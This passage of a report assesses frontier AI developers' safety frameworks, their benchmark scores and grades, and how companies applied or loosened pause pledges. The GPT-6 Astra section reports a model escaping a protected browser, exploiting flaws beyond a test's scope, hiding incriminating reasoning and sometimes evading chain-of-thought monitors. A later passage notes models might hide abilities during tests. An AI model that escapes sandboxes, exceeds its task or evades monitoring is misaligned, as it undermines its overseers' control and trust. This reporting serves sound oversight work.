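| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
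| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

No company reached 50 per cent in any dimension. Anthropic received the only full mark among the 780 scores, for committing to repeat its tests both at fixed intervals and whenever it increases a model's computing power by a set amount. Naver scored 90 per cent on the same criterion for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. But Naver had no capability threshold to compare the results with, so a high score on one criterion can mean little without the others.

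Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. For full marks, a company had to state both a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1 per cent chance a year of more than $500 million in damage, and no company did. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm could be before the company would stop.

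Meta had the highest score for risk tolerance, 22 per cent. It earned 75 per cent for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. It earned 10 per cent for attaching probabilities to them, because it had only expressed a hope of encouraging research on quantifying risk, and nothing for a fully numerical tolerance. The average of these three scores, 28 per cent, counts for four-fifths of the result. The remaining fifth is for how a company arrived at its tolerance. Meta got nothing for that either, so its score was 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 0 = 22 per cent.

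The scores for unknown risks were lower still. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to search a new model, before release and with outside help, for dangers outside the familiar categories. Nine companies scored zero. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored 10 per cent or less, for hints in their frameworks that testers might find new risks. OpenAI's 2023 beta, its version at the deadline, included a workstream for new categories of risk, so it would have scored higher on this criterion.

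For loss of control, the researchers scored companies on how they would show that a model capable of causing harm is still safe. The median score was 6 per cent. OpenAI led with 30 per cent for listing properties that would make a model safe enough, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but it did not say how it would measure them. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and Anthropic promised to make an affirmative case for safety but gave no plan for doing so. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe, so these low scores partly reflect the state of the science. Even so, a reader of the frameworks cannot tell what the companies would do if such a model arrived next year.

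The results on independent oversight are harder to excuse:

- **Risk officer:** Eight companies scored zero for having a senior executive who oversees risk management. Only Anthropic, at 75 per cent, described such a role in detail.
- **Internal audit:** Seven companies scored zero, and Microsoft had the highest score, at 50 per cent.
- **External audit:** G42 earned 90 per cent for promising annual audits, and Anthropic 75 per cent for reviews about once a year, which check whether it followed its procedures but not whether the procedures work.
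- **Board oversight:** OpenAI and Naver each earned 90 per cent for giving a board committee a say in decisions about risk. No other company scored above 25 per cent.
- **Outside evaluators:** All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

### The peer ceiling

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues call this figure the "peer ceiling". They take the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combine these scores with the usual weights. The following example, with invented companies and scores, uses three criteria of equal weight.

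| Invented company | Thresholds | Security | Audit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Company B | 10% | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Company C | 0% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

In this example, the median company scores 20 per cent and the best scores 25 per cent, but the peer ceiling is 50 per cent because each company is good at something different. The real figures follow the same pattern, with a ceiling three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score.

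The ceiling suggests that better frameworks are possible, because at least one company has already put each practice it includes in writing to that standard. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The researchers point out that companies far from the frontier may promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises.

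The ceiling is also somewhat too high as an estimate of what is feasible. It uses only the highest score on each criterion, so scoring one company too generously can raise it, while scoring one too harshly usually has no effect. A single company also might not be able to combine all the best practices.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a panel of independent experts gave companies letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The Institute repeated the exercise in summer 2026. Both editions include companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, which allows a rough comparison with those that did. The table gives the grades for safety frameworks only. Z.ai is the current name of the signatory Zhipu.ai.

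| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Not graded | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

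In summer 2026, the two signatories without a framework got a D- and an F, and so did the two companies that never signed. All five signatories with a framework got better grades. Signing without publishing a framework therefore did not go with a better grade, though nine companies are too few to generalise from. The comparison also can't show that signing improved the frameworks, because three of the five companies had published one before Seoul.

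Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F without publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, on which the panel received background information. An American or European company with nothing published could not have earned a D- in that way, so the lowest grades reflect regulation as well as the companies' own efforts.

Small grade changes between the editions mean little, because each grade is an average over reviewers who chose their own weights, and not every reviewer graded every area. Two of the eight winter panellists had also left by summer, and one new panellist had joined. Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D- without a framework, so a grade can move that much for reasons other than a better document. Anthropic's rise to B- is just as small, and it came even though the Institute criticised the company for weakening its promise to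 pause.

The Index is not an independent check on SaferAI's study, because only the panel's judgement is separate. Its four indicators for safety frameworks are SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI also supplied the underlying evidence for the summer edition. The Institute's criticism that frameworks lack numerical thresholds and independent audits therefore draws partly on the same material.

That judgement produced a different order. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the panel put Google DeepMind clearly ahead in winter and slightly ahead in summer. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to the wider range of evidence used in other assessments, such as safety research and model cards (the reports that companies publish with a model). This may explain the overall grades, but not why Google DeepMind was also ahead on safety frameworks alone. A more likely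 reason is that the panel also judged quality. In winter, the Future of Life Institute praised Meta for basing its thresholds on outcomes but objected that Meta would act on them too late. Under SaferAI's criteria, a company does not lose points for setting a threshold too high.

### Where the benchmark is stricter than the Seoul text

The criteria overlap with the Seoul commitments, but most of them go further.

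| Subject | Seoul commitments | SaferAI's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Thresholds, which may rest on capabilities alone | A probability and severity of harm for each risk |
| Finding risks | Assess risks across a model's life | Also search for unknown risks, internally and with outsiders |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy if mitigations fail | Also plan how to withdraw a model already in use |
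| Outsiders | Explain how they take part, "if at all" | Have them check risk models, tests and safeguards, and report freely |
| Governance | Internal governance, clear roles and sufficient resources | Also a risk officer, a risk committee, internal audit and anonymous reporting |

The items most important to the compliance verdicts add little to SaferAI's total score. Under its published weights, a perfect score for describing capability thresholds would add about 2.2 points out of 100, and a perfect score for a policy on halting would add about 3.3, so a company with full marks on both could still score below 10 overall.

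Some low scores do relate to promises made in Seoul, such as setting clear roles. The median score for naming who is responsible for each risk was 10 per cent. Microsoft scored highest, at 75 per cent, for delegating this responsibility to designated executives, while Google DeepMind, G42, Magic and Naver scored zero. A strict reviewer could count these low scores as a failure to meet part of the commitments, but the companies did not promise in Seoul to have an internal auditor.

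### Judgement, documents and practice

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about individual scores, and some of the scores they gave are open to challenge. They found that no company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, and gave xAI zero on that criterion. But xAI's requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions looks like such a target. The researchers may have considered it too narrow, or classed it as a measure of risk. They also gave 50 per cent both to xAI's statement that it "may" temporarily shut down a system and to Meta's clear commitment to stop development, although they say that discretionary language scores lower.

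Disputes over individual scores like these hardly affect the totals. Raising xAI's score for measurable safeguards from zero to 50 per cent would add only 0.4 points to its total. Consistently strict or generous scoring across many criteria would matter more, so gaps of one or two points, such as those between Anthropic and OpenAI or between Meta and Google DeepMind, are too small to support a ranking. The nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42 is better evidence of a real difference.

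The study's short company summaries are less reliable than its scores. NVIDIA's summary praises its "robust risk modeling methodology" and a few lines later lists risk modelling as a weakness. NVIDIA's score for a precisely defined method is zero.

SaferAI also has a stake in the result. It helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses, and three of the study's authors had co-written the risk management framework that the criteria come from. G42's third place could reflect favouritism, but a company that took SaferAI's advice would score well on SaferAI's criteria even if the marking were fair. Readers can at least check the reasons for G42's highest scores against its framework. The company promised annual external audits and named the four roles on its AI governance board.

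Another limitation is that the researchers scored only what the frameworks contain. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents, but this favoured large companies that publish a lot, and a research paper may describe something a company did only once. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harms nobody has specified in advance, but it scored zero for identifying unknown risks because its framework does not commit to such testing. Scores based only on frameworks will be too low for a careful company with a vague framework and too high for a company that ignores its detailed one.

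California's Senate Bill 53 could make this problem worse. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer precise ones. A company that replaced "will" with "may" on its lawyers' advice would lose points with SaferAI even if its engineers changed nothing. The researchers accept that detailed commitments create legal exposure, and argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

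The scores are also weak evidence that a promised measure is any good. A company can score well for thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for external audits by people who lack the necessary expertise. The study acknowledges both possibilities. Better scores would probably mean safer conduct, but the study assumes this link without testing it.

### Whether standards from older industries are premature

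The main objection to the benchmark is that aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents, and AI developers have no comparable record. The researchers concede much of this. They call their criteria "aspirational" and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that managing AI risk may require methods that do not exist yet.

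Some companies make a related argument in their frameworks. Cohere left out the risk of models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it found that studies of such risks often lacked clear threat models and mature methods. Google DeepMind did not say how much misalignment risk it would accept, because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. In 2026, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued more broadly for flexibility, on the grounds that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. For example, if a company promises to stop at a certain threshold, its staff have a reason to find that the model has not reached it. SaferAI's researchers cite his argument.

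The researchers respond that AI developers may not get the chance to learn from accidents. A model could help someone cause irreversible harm, its abilities could improve faster than the safeguards, and it might even hide what it can do during tests. These are good reasons to want a risk tolerance before the first disaster, but they do not help a company estimate the probability of one. The objection holds on that point, and the scores are consistent with it. The peer ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is only 39 per cent, the lowest of the four dimensions, so even the best available examples are weak.

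Companies need no new science to improve their governance. They can already appoint a risk officer, protect employees who report problems or let an auditor see their records. The peer ceiling for governance is 75 per cent, which shows that companies can write such commitments, but the median is only 20 per cent. The researchers describe this as a problem of adoption, whereas in risk analysis the missing methods may still have to be invented. Company size does not explain the gap. Magic, a small developer, might reasonably do without a separate audit department, but Microsoft and Amazon scored only 25 and 21 per cent. These two may well apply their ordinary corporate controls to AI without describing them in their frameworks, which would make the frameworks poor guides to their practice.

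Readers who find the benchmark premature can compare the companies with the peer ceiling, which is based on what AI companies have already written. Anthropic reaches about 63 per cent of that ceiling (34 ÷ 54), the median company a third, and Cohere about 15 per cent. The immaturity of the field therefore explains part of the low scores, but the typical framework is still far behind its peers' best work.

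### Where the scores and the compliance verdicts disagree

SaferAI's scores mostly agree with The Midas Project's verdicts of February 2025, some of which have to be inferred. The six companies that had probably kept the Seoul promise in full scored between 18 and 34 per cent, and the four that had partly kept it scored between 8 and 21. SaferAI scored the more compliant company higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs with one company from each group. In the other three pairs, Meta, which had partly kept the promise, scored higher than Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon.

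Meta did well with SaferAI because it described in detail how a model could lead to a catastrophe, for which it got the highest score of any company, 41 per cent. But it scored only 10 per cent for the security measures that would contain a dangerous model, even though it had set fairly clear goals for them. This fits the earlier inference that The Midas Project marked Meta down for its mitigations, although the two reviewers may have read different versions of the framework.

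Amazon, by contrast, probably received the full compliance verdict, but its SaferAI score is only at the median. Apart from its thresholds and promised safeguards, its main strength was a nearly three-page description of its security. This earned it 74 per cent for security measures, far more than any other company, and accounts for almost a fifth of its total score. Amazon had no graded thresholds, gave no reasons for leaving out other risks, and scored zero for checking whether its safeguards keep working. It could therefore pass a short checklist while barely addressing most of the criteria in a list of 65.

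G42 passed on compliance and SaferAI ranked it third, although its thresholds are short and imprecise. Its strength is governance, where it scored 38 per cent. If it had scored the median of 20 per cent there, its total would have been about 20 per cent, level with Google DeepMind. G42's framework is therefore clearer about who makes and checks decisions than about when a model becomes dangerous, which was the central question in Seoul.

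METR and SaferAI judged version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework very differently. METR's December 2025 edition credits it with both halt conditions. SaferAI, which also looked for a binding commitment and a worked-out process, gave it 10 per cent for its policy on halting.

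## How companies applied and revised their frameworks after the deadline

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their safety frameworks to decide how to release particular models, so at least these two frameworks had practical effects. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened their promises to stop development. Checking whether a company follows its framework takes longer than checking whether it published one, because a company can only show that it keeps a promise to stop once it has a model that might trigger that promise.

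### Models released under stronger safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. The relevant threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 did.

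Anthropic presented the decision as a precaution and said it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. But by Anthropic's own account, its policy requires the higher level of safeguards unless it has established that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. The decision was therefore less voluntary than the word "precaution" suggests, which makes it better evidence that the framework constrained the company.

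The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to give long, detailed help, and did not intend them to prevent every isolated failure.

Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost twelve days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

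OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company chose this classification even though it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

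OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and added a two-stage filter to all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also prepared for experts using the model to make known biological threats, a danger its threshold did not cover. It later reported, at the launch of GPT-5's reasoning model, that it had taken the same measures for that model.

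Both companies acted before they were sure that a model was dangerous, which is the purpose of a safety margin. Neither case tested a halt condition, because both companies judged their safeguards ready in time for the release. Almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards based on a report published only in summary. The Seoul text permits this where full publication would help attackers, but outsiders then have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

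### The first "Critical" designation

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a stronger test because the company concluded that the model had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest threshold in its framework. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

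| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra that it had held back |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
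| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The model also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. During another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws that were not part of the exercise.

OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days.

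OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions of 7 August as a response to the framework's threshold. They are close to what paragraph IV of the Seoul text asks for, since OpenAI stopped some work on a model until it had better protection. The framework had less to do with a separate two-week pause in some of the company's training, including part of Astra's. That pause followed a test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards, so the threshold may have played some part.

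It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone and also used classifiers and monitored suspicious accounts more closely.

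OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI still judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Paragraph IV leaves this judgement to each company, so OpenAI complied with the paragraph as written.

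Under the Seoul commitments, companies were supposed to set out in advance what they would do when a model crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the framework's 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to "Critical" capabilities. The company then had to settle many of the details after it already had a model with such capabilities. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

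### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In a letter on 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is the most prominent accusation that a signatory broke the commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, whose signers include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names.

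Google released the model on 25 March without a report on its safety tests. According to TIME, it published a model card with a brief section on safety 22 days later and added detailed results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The results showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google wrote that "third-party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them or mention the UK's AI Security Institute.

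The letter relies mainly on paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing their models. It also cites the promises to test models before deployment and to be transparent with the public. Fortune (2025) had already cited the transparency promise and asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, but did not get an answer.

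Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK institute and others. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as outside testers. But it said it had given the UK institute the model only after releasing it.

The table compares Google's conduct with the text in AGORA's copy.

| Part of the Seoul text | What Google did | Assessment |
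|---|---|---|
| Paragraph I: assess risks before deployment, and consider outside results "as appropriate" | Said that it had run safety tests before release; involved the UK institute afterwards | Probably kept, because the text does not require a government test before release |
| Paragraph VII and the opening passage: be transparent and report on capabilities and limitations | Published a short card after 22 days and detailed results after 34 | Kept late, though the text sets no deadline for each model |
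| Paragraph VIII: explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Mentioned unnamed testers in April and named some in August | Kept from April on a lenient reading, but not until August on a strict one |

The complaint is therefore strongest on the paragraph that the letter emphasised. The words "if at all" would have allowed Google to say that no government had tested the model before release, so they are a poor excuse for declining to answer the question for months.

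Google defended the delay by saying the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said in April that the company would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But days earlier Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The signatories of the letter argued that a model anyone can use has been deployed, whatever the company calls it. They are right about the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is most useful when people start using the model, but the Seoul text does not define deployment.

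The letter asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say who outside the company tested each model and when. These requests go further than the Seoul text and would fill the gaps in it that left the complaint open to dispute.

Google's safety reporting was similar to that of other companies. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its deep research tool, TIME noted, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) described Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was "not a frontier model". That argument fits the Seoul definition reasonably well, because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said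 the group had concentrated on Google because its AI laboratory is based in London.

### Signatories with no evidence of application

Google's test results are evidence that it at least measured a model for dangerous capabilities. We found no case in which Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA or xAI declared that a model had reached a threshold and added safeguards. These nine companies may still have followed their frameworks, since a company whose models stay below its thresholds has nothing to declare, and Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds.

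There is more reason for doubt about xAI, because the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that the company had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. Eight signatories never published a framework.

### What the Seoul text lets a company change

Under the commitments, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. The clause refers to the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which can be read in two ways. Under the broad reading, a company may change anything in those paragraphs, including the promise to halt, as long as it explains the change. The narrow reading
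 allows changes to a company's methods, such as its tests or the level of a threshold, but not to the promises.

The narrow reading is better. Under the broad reading, a company could abandon every promise by publishing an explanation, and paragraph IV's statement that companies "commit not to develop or deploy" a model would mean very little. The clause also gives the evolving state of the science as the reason for allowing changes. A revision can therefore meet the openness requirement and still conflict with paragraph IV.

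### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025. Under the first version, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after mitigation was "medium" or lower. The second version lets the company release a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's change to its release limit is smaller than Fortune (2025) suggests. Fortune contrasted the old limit of "medium" with OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models, but the old limit applied to risk after mitigation and the new label applies to risk before it. A highly capable model with strong safeguards could therefore be released under both versions. The main loss is that OpenAI no longer specifies the level to which safeguards must reduce risk.

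OpenAI made another change that is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. It said it might adjust its safeguards if rivals lacked comparable ones, and Fortune reported that the company would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Google's February 2025 reservation rests on the same argument and faces the same objection, that paragraph IV makes no exception for competitors. A second dangerous model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break.

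OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, because it did not think persuasion met its definition of severe harm. It would rely instead on monitoring and on rules against using its models in political campaigns. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because the first version's "critical" level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses which severe risks to cover, so dropping the category publicly and with a reason is within the rules.

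In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI justified its changes in general terms, saying that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. It also claimed to have strengthened the requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disputes the value of this, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company has to be.

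OpenAI disclosed the revision and gave reasons, so it kept that part of the Seoul promise. The exception for rivals conflicts with paragraph IV, but OpenAI justified the release of Astra by arguing that its own safeguards were sufficient, not by relying on the exception.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

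The case for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, it may just let less careful ones overtake it. Karnofsky's argument that rigid commitments distort risk assessment is also a reason for some flexibility.

The first argument has some force, but the condition could exempt Anthropic in most of the situations that matter. Epoch AI's index shows that leads in AI are usually short. In a close race, Anthropic would have no duty to pause, although that is when a company has the least time to develop safeguards and the strongest temptation to go without them. A company with a long lead would lose little by pausing. Karnofsky's argument supports flexible thresholds better than it supports an exception based on competitors, because a company's position in the race has no bearing on whether its model is dangerous.

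The Future of Life Institute called the revision a "walk-back" and urged Anthropic to reverse it. Anthropic met the Seoul text's openness requirement by publishing the new policy and defending its approach. On the narrow reading of the clause on evolving approaches, however, it gave up part of what it had promised. The commitment in Paragraph IV does not depend on how far ahead a company is.

### Changes at Google DeepMind and Meta

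Google DeepMind has widened its framework but, in the Institute's view, weakened its promise to pause. By mid-2026 the framework covered harmful manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The Institute credited these additions but asked the company to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". It also found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. Google had already qualified its promises in February 2025, when it said its adoption of the protocols might depend on other companies.

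Meta's changes were also mixed. The Institute credited the company with a more detailed account of risks and with provisions on loss of control, for which its 2025 framework had no threshold. It also listed Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause. The report's executive summary includes neither Meta's new wording nor its reasons, so the verdict on Meta is less certain than those on OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta gave no public reasons, it broke the clause on evolving approaches even on the broad reading.

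In December 2025 METR still found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the frameworks of all four companies. Anthropic's rewrite came later, and the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta may have too. METR may also have counted promises that the Institute's reviewers considered too heavily qualified, as OpenAI's already were.

### How widespread the weakening is

Two reviews have looked for weakened commitments across several companies. In one, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that some commitments had become less specific or weaker "without clear justification". They recommend that companies publish change logs that give reasons, because outsiders otherwise cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened commitment.

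The Seoul text calls for such reasons. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain a policy on updates, so the companies had accepted that revisions should be orderly. A company that posts a new version without explaining what it removed has done only part of what it promised, even if the new version is better overall.

SaferAI's researchers also warn about companies that measure risk relative to their competitors. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others can treat the lower level as normal and lower theirs too, without any single revision looking dramatic. A fixed risk tolerance would make the overall decline visible.

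In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own red lines, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". These four were the only companies in the Institute's nine-company index that had met the strict standard for thresholds at the deadline. The other two companies that had met it, G42 and Microsoft, were not in the index.

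Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This lack of neutrality is a reason for caution about the grades, but it matters less for the claim that companies changed their pledges, which readers can check by comparing the documents. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are well documented.

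The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI restricted its work on Astra. OpenAI had weakened its written promise more than a year earlier, yet it still held back part of the model's development when the model approached a threshold. A company that weakens its promise does not always act less cautiously, but outsiders have less to hold it to when it decides to go ahead.

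In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each company had promised in Seoul to stop on its own, but according to the Institute, these new proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms others could verify.
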